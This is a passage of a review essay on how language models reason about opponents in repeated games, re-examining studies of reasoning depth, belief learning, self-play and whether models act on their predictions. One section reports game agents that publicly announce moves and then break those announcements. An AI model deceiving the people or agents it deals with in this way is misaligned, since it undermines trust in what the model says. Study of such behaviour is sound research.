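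Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the recursive version, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, and the model had to play one level above it. In the inductive version, the prompt did not mention levels, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves against other players. The table shows how often the models made the move the researchers scored as correct. The inductive figures are for the least noisy of three kinds of history.

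| Game | Sonnet 4.6, level stated | Other three models, level stated | All four models, past moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

The recursive results are good evidence that three of these models can reason about an opponent's reasoning, at least when they know where the chain starts and how long it is. In the ring game, they scored far above the one-third that the subtraction shortcut would achieve. Their moves were also nearly always consistent with the opponent's move they predicted in their reasoning traces.

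When Sonnet 4.6 had to go beyond level 4, it usually stopped one level short, although its individual steps were correct. The prompts also change at this point. They describe shallower opponents in words, such as a player who assumes that the other is a basic strategist, but only label the deeper ones "Level 4", "Level 5" and so on. Sonnet may have miscounted from the label rather than reached a limit, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with this design.

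### Inferring the level from past moves

In the inductive version, which is closer to a repeated game, models have to infer an opponent's level from its play. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that this makes accuracy fall sharply. But they count a move as correct only if it is the best response to an opponent that always makes the typical move for its level. The opponents in the histories sometimes made other moves, which changes the best response.

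In the auction's least noisy histories, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63 per cent of the time and usually bids higher otherwise. The scored answer, 6, would earn 3.0 on average against these bids. A bid of 7 would earn 3.9, because it also beats the opponent's occasional bids of 6.

Repeating the same calculation at every depth gives a perfect player's score. That player would bid one more than the scored answer at eight of the ten depths and match it at only one, so it would be marked correct 10 per cent of the time and within one level 90 per cent of the time. The four models were marked correct 10 to 18 per cent of the time and within one level 78 to 90 per cent of the time. Their low accuracy in the auction is therefore about what we would expect if they were responding well to the bids they saw.

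The gap is even wider in the demand game. A level-1 opponent demands 19 about 41 per cent of the time and smaller amounts otherwise. The scored answer, 18, earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5. In the money-request game, the models usually asked for 70 against the deepest opponent, when the scored answer was 50. Asking for 70 always earns 70, while asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, because that opponent makes its typical move only about three-quarters of the time. Zhang and Sarkar nevertheless describe the choice of 70 as falling back to the level-0 move.

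These calculations don't prove that the models reasoned this way, which would require checking their individual moves against each history. But they make the low scores poor evidence that the models failed to infer an opponent's level.

Zhang and Sarkar also looked for reasoning traces in which the model wrote that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Each model was more accurate in trials where it did this. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 40 per cent with such a statement and 19 per cent without, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's was 21 and 10 per cent. The comparison pools all the games and noise levels, so these statements may be more common in easier trials. The pattern also does not hold between models. Sonnet 4.6 made such statements in only 6 per cent of trials, the lowest rate of the four, but was slightly more accurate overall than the others.

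### Models that stop before they have to

A model that can reason ten levels deep may have good reason to stop earlier. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) first told eight models how many levels their opponents reasoned in three games. Most could respond correctly to opponents that reasoned quite deeply, and many of their errors in the guessing game were arithmetic mistakes. The researchers then withheld this information and let the models decide how many levels to reason.

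The free-choice test used an unfamiliar guessing game in which eleven players chose numbers between 1,250 and 8,761, and the target was 90 per cent of the average. A player who starts from the midpoint chooses about 3,650 at level 3 and about 3,285 at level 4, and needs fourteen levels to reach the equilibrium of 1,250. Six of the eight models most often stopped at level 3 or 4, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and both versions of Claude 3.7. Of the other two, o3-mini most often stopped at level 9 and a small Mistral model at level 1.

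Some models reasoned through more levels than they used in their final answer. Claude 3.7 with reasoning switched on did this in 37 per cent of its runs. In one trace, it calculated the level-4 number, predicted that most players would use between one and three levels, and returned to level 3. The prompt described the other players as human, so stopping at level 3 was sensible. The models reasoned more deeply when the prompt described their opponents as AI systems.

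The depth a model chooses therefore depends partly on its beliefs about the other players, so it does not show the limit of the model's ability. It may also depend on the instructions. The prompt for this test explained levels 0 and 1 and asked the model to write one step of reasoning for each level, which suggested this way of thinking. Still, the results fit those of *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). According to Zhang and Sarkar, that paper found that reasoning models used about three levels in a different set of guessing games, while people used fewer than two.

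The models behaved differently when the chain of best responses did not settle. In the original money-request game, players ask for 11 to 20 and earn a bonus of 20 for asking exactly one less than the opponent. The best responses fall from 20 and eventually jump back up, so there is no final level. Several models switched to looking for the equilibrium, in which players choose at random from 15 to 20, but then kept choosing the same one or two numbers. In one trace, o3-mini reasoned that all six numbers earned the same and picked 15 because it was the lowest. An opponent that noticed this habit could ask for 14 every time and collect the bonus.

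A program outside the model can also supply the levels of reasoning. In *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, proposed a strategy and then responses to it. A program simulated these responses, kept the best ones and repeated the process. The resulting strategies were stronger and harder to exploit than those the model chose directly. However, the model only had to reason one step at a time, because the program kept track of the levels.

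### Why repeated play can look like deeper reasoning

People's guesses fall towards 0 when they play the guessing game several times. *Evolutionary Strategies with Analogy Partitions in p-guessing Games* (2021) notes that economists can explain this by learning, without assuming implausibly deep reasoning. If everyone first guesses 36.7 and then guesses two-thirds of the previous round's average, the next four guesses are 24.5, 16.3, 10.9 and 7.2. By the fifth round, the formula for a single game would put these players at level 4.8, even though they reason only one step beyond the previous round each time.

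To measure how deeply a player reasons in a repeated game, researchers need to know what it expected the others to do in each round. Its moves could change because it is reasoning more deeply or because it is applying the same reasoning to new information. It may also still be learning even if its moves stay the same.

### Contributions that stayed level

Teo used a repeated game to test whether Qwen 2.5 models revise their reasoning as they play. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor loses 0.6. A player who cares only about its own earnings should contribute nothing.

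The experiment covered 360 combinations of settings: six model sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, five temperatures, two levels of compression, versions with and without training to follow instructions, and three ways of describing the game. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Average contributions rose for every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3B model with a competitive description of the game, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round.

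Teo concludes that these models are "static" players, which retrieve a level of reasoning associated with the type of game and keep to it. The contributions don't establish this, because the game cannot separate the levels. A player who cares only about its own earnings contributes nothing at level 1 or any higher level. Contributing 10 tokens could reflect generosity or not having thought about the game, but it doesn't show whether a player is at level 1 or level 5.

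Another of Teo's results suggests a different reason for the flat contributions. When the prompt stated what the others would contribute on average, the 32B model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, compared with the usual 0.5 to 0.7 for people who match others' contributions. The model's contributions therefore did depend on what it expected from others.

Players who partly match each other's contributions can keep giving the same amount even if they update their beliefs correctly. Suppose each of four copies of a model contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the average it expects from the others. If all four start at 10, each sees the others contribute 10, expects 10 again and contributes 10 again. Human groups are more mixed. Some members give little or nothing, and those who partly match the others then contribute less. Four copies of one model may never see behaviour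 that should change their expectations, so a better test of whether a model learns would be to group it with three programs whose contributions fall steadily.

### What happens in the last round

Another test is whether models cooperate less in a known final round, when cooperation can no longer bring anything in return. The 32B model did respond to the length of the game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when there was always an 80 per cent chance of another round than when the game had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one. Teo treats the exception as noise and concludes that the models do not reason backwards from the end.

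The announcement of the final round may have confused the models, because the example prompt describes a ten-round game but lists the results of only two rounds before stating that the current round is the last. The models also had to reply with only a number, which gave them little opportunity to reason before answering. Since contributing reduces a player's own earnings in every round, a model that gives 10 tokens throughout may not be trying to maximise its earnings.

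A ten-round prisoner's dilemma would measure depth better. If a level-0 player follows grim trigger, a level-1 player's best response, with the payoffs used earlier, is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. A level-2 player expects that and defects from round nine, a level-3 player defects from round eight, and so on. Each level from 1 to 10 starts defecting in a different round.

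*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports round-by-round results for 25 models in ten-round cooperation games, in which some of the larger models respond to the game's end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. A level-1 player would do this, but it is also the best choice for a deeper reasoner that expects its opponent to cooperate until the end, so the pattern does not show that Gemini 3 Pro is incapable of a second step of reasoning.

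Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Its reasoning traces refer to fairness and mutual benefit, so it may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have considered that defecting in the last round could not affect later play. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round. This is consistent with a level-10 player, which would defect from the start, but also with a player that treated each round as a separate game.

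These comparisons work only if the players know when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma and cooperated about 90 per cent of the time throughout. The first version of the paper scored this against the prediction that rational players always defect. A later version withdrew that comparison because the prompts never gave the length of the game.

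### Recursion or trend-following

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to find out directly why models do better with a longer history. In their game, 50 copies of GPT-5 decide in each of six rounds whether to join a project. Each agent has a private value between 0 and 49. Joining pays

value + β × (number who join) − cost,

where the cost is announced at the start of the round. The factor β sets how much each agent's payoff depends on the others. The researchers used 0.25 for weak dependence and 0.75 for strong.

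An agent can find the equilibrium by reasoning in steps. Suppose β is 0.25, the cost is 27.49, and the agents' values are spread evenly. If the agents ignore each other, the 22 with values of 28 or more join. Once the others take those 22 into account, joining becomes worthwhile for more of them, and the total rises to 28, then 29, then 30, where it stops. Stronger dependence requires deeper reasoning. With strong dependence and a cost of 42.49, the equilibrium is also 30, but the chain starts at 7 and takes nine more steps to get there.

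The equilibrium depends only on the current cost, so past rounds should make no difference to players who are already playing it. Liu and colleagues used the same six costs in four different orders. In two, the cost moved steadily up or down. In the other two, it jumped between high and low values, either starting at the extremes and converging on the middle or starting in the middle and diverging. They argue that the order should not matter if agents reason recursively, but that if agents follow trends, history should help mainly when the cost moves steadily.

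The table shows the results when agents could see the last three rounds. The deviation is the typical gap between the number of agents who joined and the equilibrium number. The slope is the change in the number who joined for each step up in cost, and it should be −10 at equilibrium.

| Order of costs | Weak: deviation with history | Weak: slope without → with history | Strong: deviation with history | Strong: slope without → with history |
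|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 0.8 | −8.5 → −9.8 | 5.6 | −6.3 → −8.3 |
| Decreasing | 2.1 | −7.8 → −9.8 | 6.4 | −4.0 → −8.3 |
| Converging jumps | 7.3 | −4.2 → −7.1 | 14.2 | −0.4 → −3.0 |
| Diverging jumps | 3.3 | −2.3 → −9.2 | 8.8 | +0.3 → −6.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents are extrapolating trends, because history largely stops helping when the cost jumps around. This is roughly what happened in the converging order with strong dependence, where history reduced the deviation only from 18.7 to 14.2. But history did help in the diverging order. With weak dependence, it cut the deviation from 17.2 to 3.3, a larger improvement than in either steady order. With strong dependence, the agents did not respond to the cost at all without history, but had a slope of −6.1 with it.

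The difference between the two jumping orders may come from which costs appear first. Without history, GPT-5 responds too weakly to the cost, so its largest errors are at the highest and lowest values. The converging order begins with those two values, when the agents have seen at most one earlier round. The diverging order begins with middle costs, where the errors are small, and reaches the extremes only after several rounds. This timing would favour the diverging order even if the agents ignored trends.

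The results without history also differed with the order of costs, which is puzzling because these agents see only the current cost and cannot know the order. With weak dependence, their deviation ranged from 6.2 in the increasing order to 17.2 in the diverging one. Either the results vary a good deal from run to run or something else differed between the conditions, and either possibility makes the comparison between orders less reliable.

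Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-Plus, which was generally further from equilibrium. Three rounds of history slightly increased its deviation in the decreasing order (from 10.0 to 11.0 with weak dependence) but reduced it in the diverging order (from 16.3 to 11.9). A model that mainly followed trends should have shown the opposite pattern.

A more basic objection to using this equilibrium as the standard is that playing it is the best choice only if the other agents also play it, and in the experiment they often did not. Suppose an agent with a value of 25 faces strong dependence and a cost of 42.49. At equilibrium 30 agents join, so the agent would earn about 5 points by joining. If earlier rounds suggest that only 20 others will join, it would lose 1.7 points by joining and should stay out. By the experiment's standard, that choice is a departure from recursive reasoning,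 even though the agent correctly used the earlier rounds to predict the others.

A good player in a repeated game uses the history of play to judge how deeply the others reason, then reasons one step further. Researchers could test for this by scoring each agent's decision on its payoff given the number who joined. An agent that predicts the others well would score well even when the group as a whole is far from equilibrium, while one that merely continues a trend would score badly whenever the cost changes direction.

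## Wrong assumptions about who the other player is

A language model's initial belief about its opponent often comes from the prompt, which may describe the opponent as a person, another AI or a copy of the model itself. If that belief is wrong but gives some probability to the opponent's true identity, the model's forecasts can still improve, by the grain-of-truth theorem. But if it gives the true identity no probability, more evidence can make the model more confident without making it accurate.

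### Becoming certain of something false

Suppose the opponent cooperates at random in half of all rounds. The learner considers only two possible cooperation probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each cooperation multiplies the odds of 0.9 against 0.2 by 4.5, and each defection divides them by eight. Since the two moves are equally common, the evidence gradually favours 0.2.

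The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the speed of this drift. It measures how quickly, on average, evidence builds up against a hypothesis in comparison with the truth. If the opponent really cooperates with probability *p* and the hypothesis says *q*, the divergence is

*p* ln(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)).

The divergence is 0 when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.51 for the hypothesis of 0.9 and 0.22 for the hypothesis of 0.2. The expected log-odds move towards the hypothesis with the smaller divergence by the difference, about 0.29 a round. After 20 rounds, they correspond to odds of about 315 to 1 in favour of 0.2. The learner then forecasts cooperation at about 0.20, although the true rate is 0.5, and more rounds will not improve its forecasts.

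Ten cooperations in 20 rounds are strong evidence against a cooperation probability of 0.2, which would produce about four on average and ten or more in only about one match in 385. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list, so one of them can become the most probable even if it fits the data poorly. If the learner had initially given the true value, 0.5, a probability of just one in a thousand, that hypothesis would typically have overtaken 0.2 after about 28 rounds.

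The hypothesis with the smallest divergence can be further from the true cooperation rate than another hypothesis. If the true rate is 0.8 and the learner allows only 0.99 and 0.55, it settles on 0.55 even though 0.99 is closer, because each defection is strong evidence against a hypothesis that almost rules defection out. The hypothesis that the opponent always cooperates has infinite divergence, since a single defection eliminates it.

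### Where misspecified learning comes to rest

In a game, a player's belief affects its actions, and its actions can affect what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define an equilibrium for this feedback loop in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is a best response to its belief, and that belief includes only the hypotheses that diverge least from what the player observes when everyone plays these strategies. If each player's hypotheses include the truth and its observations distinguish the truth from the other hypotheses, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

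In one example, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then sees a second. The two performances are unrelated, but the instructor believes that each score equals the last one plus the effect of the praise or criticism. Poor performances are usually followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones, simply because extreme results are rare. The instructor therefore concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, starts to criticise some good performances as well, and keeps seeing results that seem to confirm this mistake.

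Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it must settle. They also leave out players who consider how their moves will affect others' later play, so the theorem applies better to short-sighted agents than to patient ones.

In a simple coordination game, the agent's starting belief can decide the outcome. Cooperating yields 4 if the opponent also cooperates and 0 otherwise, while defecting always yields 2. The opponent copies the agent's last move 90 per cent of the time. The agent wrongly thinks that the opponent ignores its moves, and again considers only two possible rates of cooperation by the opponent, 0.9 and 0.2.

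| Agent's belief | What the agent does | How often the opponent then cooperates | Best-fitting hypothesis | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Cooperates | 90% | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | Defects | 10% | 0.2 | 2 |

Both rows are stable. An agent that starts in the second row loses 1.6 points a round, and making it cooperate once would probably not help. It would see the opponent cooperate in the next round and treat this as chance, because none of its hypotheses include an opponent that reacts. By contrast, cooperating once would have corrected the beliefs of the two tit-for-tat players stuck in mutual defection earlier.

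### What models expect of people and of other models

The two-thirds guessing game is a good way to measure what a model assumes about its opponents. A player gains nothing by being generous, so a change in its guess should mostly reflect a change in what it expects the others to guess. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent, which were only described in the prompt: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you".

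Of the 28 models, 21 changed their guess depending on the opponent. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, guessed about the same against every opponent or showed irregular patterns. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against all of them.

Kim did not score these guesses against real play, but the published averages let us do so for the AI opponents. The 28 models guessed 8.6 on average when they thought they were playing other AIs, so the best guess against that group would have been about 5.8. Thirteen models typically guessed 0, as though every AI played the equilibrium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, with a median guess of 5. Against people, the winning number is about 24, so a guess of 20 is quite good. Many of these models predicted people more accurately than they predicted each other.

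The best guess depends on which AIs take part. In a group made up of the thirteen models that typically guessed 0, the best guess would have been about 1. Their assumption was therefore nearly right for models like themselves but wrong for a mixed group, which "other AI models" could equally well mean.

Kim interprets the differences as self-awareness and concludes that models rank themselves above other AIs. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the evidence that models expect AIs to reason more deeply than people. Adding "like you" lowered the typical guess in only eight of the 21 models, and the average change was 1.15 points. A model could also guess lower because "like you" suggests that its opponents will all reach the same answer, even if it has no view about who is more rational.

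Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found a similar pattern in eight models from 2025 when they varied the opponent's identity in a guessing game. They counted the steps each model took to reach its final number, up to ten. Against a human, the models averaged between 2.1 and 5.3 steps. Against an unspecified language model, five of the eight averaged at least 9.6, mostly by jumping straight to the equilibrium. The other three, DeepSeek R1 and both versions of Claude 3.7, averaged about four. Some models reasoned that a language model learns from human text and so would play only a level or so above people. Jumping to the equilibrium assumes that the other language model will do the same, which was false for three of the eight.

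All eight reached the maximum against "yourself". This belief can be self-fulfilling, because if every copy receives the same prompt and chooses the equilibrium for that reason, each copy is right about the others.

### Whether "it plays like me" is a sound assumption

A model might predict another model by working out what it would do itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to do this did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues argued that this is one case of a broader pattern in which models predict similar models better. They found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what similarity would explain. If they are right, a model's own likely behaviour is useful evidence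 about a closely related model but less useful about one built differently.

Wang and colleagues tested how well the program they had found for one rock-paper-scissors player could describe the others. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, although GPT 5.1 comes from a different company. The program for GPT OSS 120B described the other models poorly. The programs for people also described language models poorly, and vice versa. Because the researchers refitted each program's parameters to the player it was describing, a good match means that two players learn in a similar way, though they may still make different moves.

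*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three frontier models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, play simulated nuclear crises against each other and predict the opponent's action each turn. It scored the predictions against the actual moves on an escalation scale that put strategic nuclear war at 1,000 points. In open-ended games, the average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 also underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points.

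Each model played mostly against the other two, so differences in these errors may reflect the different mix of opponents as well as forecasting skill. The models also used the history of the crisis when forecasting, so the forecasts cannot be used to infer what one model expects of another from its name alone. GPT-5.2's bias is more informative, because a forecaster that noticed it was consistently 43 points too low could correct this by adding 43. If the bias stayed that large late in each crisis, GPT-5.2 was failing to learn from its errors, but if it appeared only in the early turns, the problem was the starting belief.

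### Playing against one's own name

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models cooperate differently when told that they are playing themselves. Two models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, both received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed returned 0.8 to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told each model that its opponent was another AI agent. In the other, they gave the model's own name as the opponent, so GPT-4o would read that it was playing GPT-4o.

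In the first two studies, this was a lie, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3 235B. The prompts also told each model to put the common good first, told it to maximise its own points, or gave it neither instruction. The researchers ran 100 games for each combination. The table covers games in which both players had the same instruction, and shows how much more or less each model contributed per round when it saw its own name.

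| Study and instruction | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, common good | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Study 1, no aim given | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Study 1, own points | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Study 2, common good | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Study 2, no aim given | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Study 2, own points | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

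In Study 1, models with the cooperative instruction gave less when they saw their own name, and models with the selfish instruction gave more. Study 2 reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasoning or repeating the opponent's identity every round. Long and Teplica describe the effect in Study 2 as slightly smaller, but for the games in the table it almost vanished, and it reversed for two of the models with the selfish instruction. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from the repeated reminders or the request for reasoning. In a few traces from Study 1, Claude Sonnet 4 interpreted the reminders as emphasising competition.

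The name affected play before the models could learn anything from it. In the first round of Study 1, when there was no history to read, the name raised or lowered contributions by about 2 or 3 points for every model except Llama 4 Maverick. Later rounds are harder to interpret because both players' prompts changed at once, so each model was also responding to an opponent that behaved differently.

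In Study 3, four real copies of one model played together, with 50 games for each setting. With the cooperative instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when it saw its own name, whereas in the two-player studies it had given less. The larger group and different co-players might explain this reversal, but a fixed preference for or against copies of itself would not easily do so.

Long and Teplica suspect that the models were reacting to what they know about their own abilities, since in some traces the models mention that both players reason equally well. The experiment collected no forecasts, so it cannot test this. A model with the cooperative instruction might give less because it expects its copy to defect, or because it cares less about a copy's points.

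### Trust in forecasts and trust in actions

In *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf tested six small open-weight models, most of them from 2024, in ten-round games. In one condition, the models gave their own move and a prediction of the opponent's next move in the same answer. The three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

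Gunal and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models stayed trusting, and that this reduced both their scores and the accuracy of their forecasts. The results for Qwen 7B fit the claim about scores. When it also had to predict, its total fell from 841 to 686 points, while the totals of the other two larger models barely changed. After cooperating in a round in which its opponent defected, it cooperated again 95 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when it did not have to predict. Its forecasts were 63 per cent accurate, the lowest of the six models. But the smaller Qwen 3B had the most accurate forecasts, at 81 per cent, so trust did not consistently reduce accuracy across the Qwen models.

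Even for Qwen 7B, misplaced trust explains only part of the loss. It predicted cooperation in 61 per cent of rounds and its opponents cooperated in about 53 per cent, so it was only slightly too optimistic overall. But it cooperated in 74 per cent of rounds, so in at least 13 per cent it must have cooperated while predicting a defection. Qwen 7B cooperated unusually often, although it didn't predict cooperation unusually often. Falcon 7B predicted cooperation in 70 per cent of rounds, was right 79 per cent of the time, and cooperated in only 57 per cent of rounds.

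In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected trust ratings from larger models. Groups of five agents, drawn from GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent privately planned a move, announced one publicly and then made its real choice. Afterwards, it rated every other agent from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). The prompts did not name the models, so the ratings depended on conduct.

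In groups of identical models, the ratings matched the agents' honesty quite well. Across the 18 combinations of model and game, the correlation between the average rating and the share of broken announcements was about −0.87. The ratings also changed as the agents' behaviour changed. In the public goods game, every Claude agent broke its first announcement, and the average rating after that round was 1.0. By the last round, they were breaking only 8 per cent of their announcements, and the average rating had risen to 4.2.

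However, these ratings measured honesty better than cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each earns 3.8 more points by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. If all order the cheap dish, each gets 3 points; if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. Groups of Llama agents usually said they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points a round but gave each other an average rating of 1.07. An agent that predicted defection from these ratings would have been wrong nearly every time.

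The reverse happened when one Llama agent joined four Claude agents. When the Llama agent announced first, it earned 0.02 points a round and the Claude agents earned 2.62. Its rating of them still rose, from 2.1 in the first half of the match to 3.3 in the second. Shi and colleagues say the losses occurred because Llama treats announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 do not.

The payoffs suggest a different explanation, because they are what we would expect if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one about half the time. Only 14 per cent of the Claude agents' announcements were false, so they must usually have announced the expensive dish truthfully. The rising trust was therefore a reasonable judgement of their honesty. An agent that believed those announcements and wanted to maximise its own points would also have ordered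 the expensive dish.

### Telling a wrong belief from a changed preference

A model that behaves differently towards a copy of itself may start with a wrong belief about the copy, hold a belief that evidence fails to correct, or have a different preference about how to treat a copy. All three can produce the same contributions, but a wrong starting belief does little harm in a long match if the model learns, and a different preference may not be an error at all.

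To separate them, a researcher could run the same random program against a model twice, describing the program once as a copy of the model and once as another AI. The program should ignore the model's moves, so that the model's choices cannot change the evidence. The researcher would ask the model to forecast the program's move each round, using a separate context so that the question does not affect play.

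Suppose the program cooperates with probability 0.8, and the model knows that the rate is either 0.8 or 0.3. If calling the program a "copy" makes the model 90 per cent sure of the higher rate, and calling it "another AI" makes it 50 per cent sure, its first forecasts of cooperation are 0.75 and 0.55. After ten typical rounds, a Bayesian learner's two forecasts would differ by only about 0.002. If the model's forecasts still differed by nearly 0.20, it would not be using the evidence to correct its initial belief.

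Preferences need a separate test because a player's beliefs can also affect its choice in most rounds. In the last round of Long and Teplica's game, a player that cares only about its own points should contribute nothing, whatever it expects the other to do. A larger last-round contribution when playing a copy would therefore suggest a changed preference. However, a model that cares only about its own points may also contribute more if it reasons that a copy will make the same choice as it does. If both contribute *x* points, each ends the round with 10 + 0.6*x*, so contributing everything appears best. To rule this out, the researcher could show the model the other player's last-round contribution before it chooses its own.

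| Explanation | First forecast | Gap between forecasts after many identical rounds | Choice after seeing the other's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting belief | Depends on the label | Nearly disappears | Same for both labels |
| Belief that evidence fails to correct | Depends on the label | Remains | Same for both labels |
| Changed preference | Same for both labels | None | Depends on the label |

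Some experiments already use parts of this design. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) varies a partner's reputation separately from its strategy, so the effects of the two can be compared. It also includes a harmony game, in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. A selfish player that understands the payoffs should always cooperate in this game, so if its choice changed with the partner's reputation, a different belief about the partner could not be the reason.

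The same difficulty arises in experiments with people. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and exchanged messages with a partner every round. Their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against another person and unconditional cooperation against an AI. They may have expected the AI to be more forgiving, or felt less need to punish a machine. As the next step, the paper proposes asking people what they believe about the AI.

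## Whether models act on their predictions

A model can predict its opponent's move correctly and then ignore the prediction when choosing its own. GPT-4 did this in 2023, and asking it to state its prediction before choosing a move largely fixed the problem. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, acts on the predictions it writes down, so its losses come mainly from wrong predictions. Smaller models that answer without reasoning often choose moves that do not follow from the beliefs they state.

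### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

The clearest early case comes from the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The best move is always to match the other player, so against an opponent that doesn't react, a player only needs to predict the opponent's next move.

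People often solve this game by taking turns. Akata and colleagues therefore paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between football and ballet for ten rounds. GPT-4 always chose the option worth more points to it, so it matched the program in only five rounds and earned 50 points, when matching every move would have earned 85. GPT-4 still did not alternate when the researchers relabelled the options, adjusted the payoffs or changed the story used to describe the game.

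When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. So although sticking to a favourite can be a sensible way to make the other player give in, GPT-4 did not expect the program to do so. When GPT-4 read the same kind of match as an outside observer, it predicted the moves correctly from round 3.

Akata and colleagues then combined the two steps in a procedure they call social chain-of-thought. In each round, the model first predicts the other player's move and then chooses its own move based on that prediction. With this procedure, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 and matched the program in eight rounds, which works out to 71 points. It would have earned the same by acting on the forecasts it could already make as a player. The gain therefore came from using the forecasts, and there is no sign that the forecasts improved.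 Kang treats this procedure as a simple case of a more general predict-then-act method.

The procedure also helped with human partners. In an experiment, 195 people each played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, either with or without the prediction step. In the battle of the sexes, the prediction step increased coordination and raised the participants' scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, where predicting the next move is less useful, mutual cooperation rose slightly but scores did not clearly change.

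Some later models coordinate without help. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the last rounds of repeated battle-of-the-sexes games. GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. These results do not show whether Llama predicted badly or did not act on good predictions.

Mistral Large 2, a model from 2024, did not always act on its correct predictions. In *Position* (2024), a paper on how researchers test models' understanding of other minds, it played the battle of the sexes with partners that always made the same choice. It predicted their moves correctly 95 per cent of the time but scored 1.7 points a round less than the best possible play. A mismatch lowers the score by at most 10 points, so wrong predictions in 5 per cent of rounds can explain at most 0.5 points of that shortfall. The rest came from rounds in which the model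 predicted correctly but did not play the best response.

Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap using probes. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best response to the probe's prediction of the opponent would have achieved 96 per cent of the possible improvement over the model's own play. The gap also appears outside games. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples in which gpt-oss-20b, moving through a grid, correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction.

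### From belief to action in a reasoning trace

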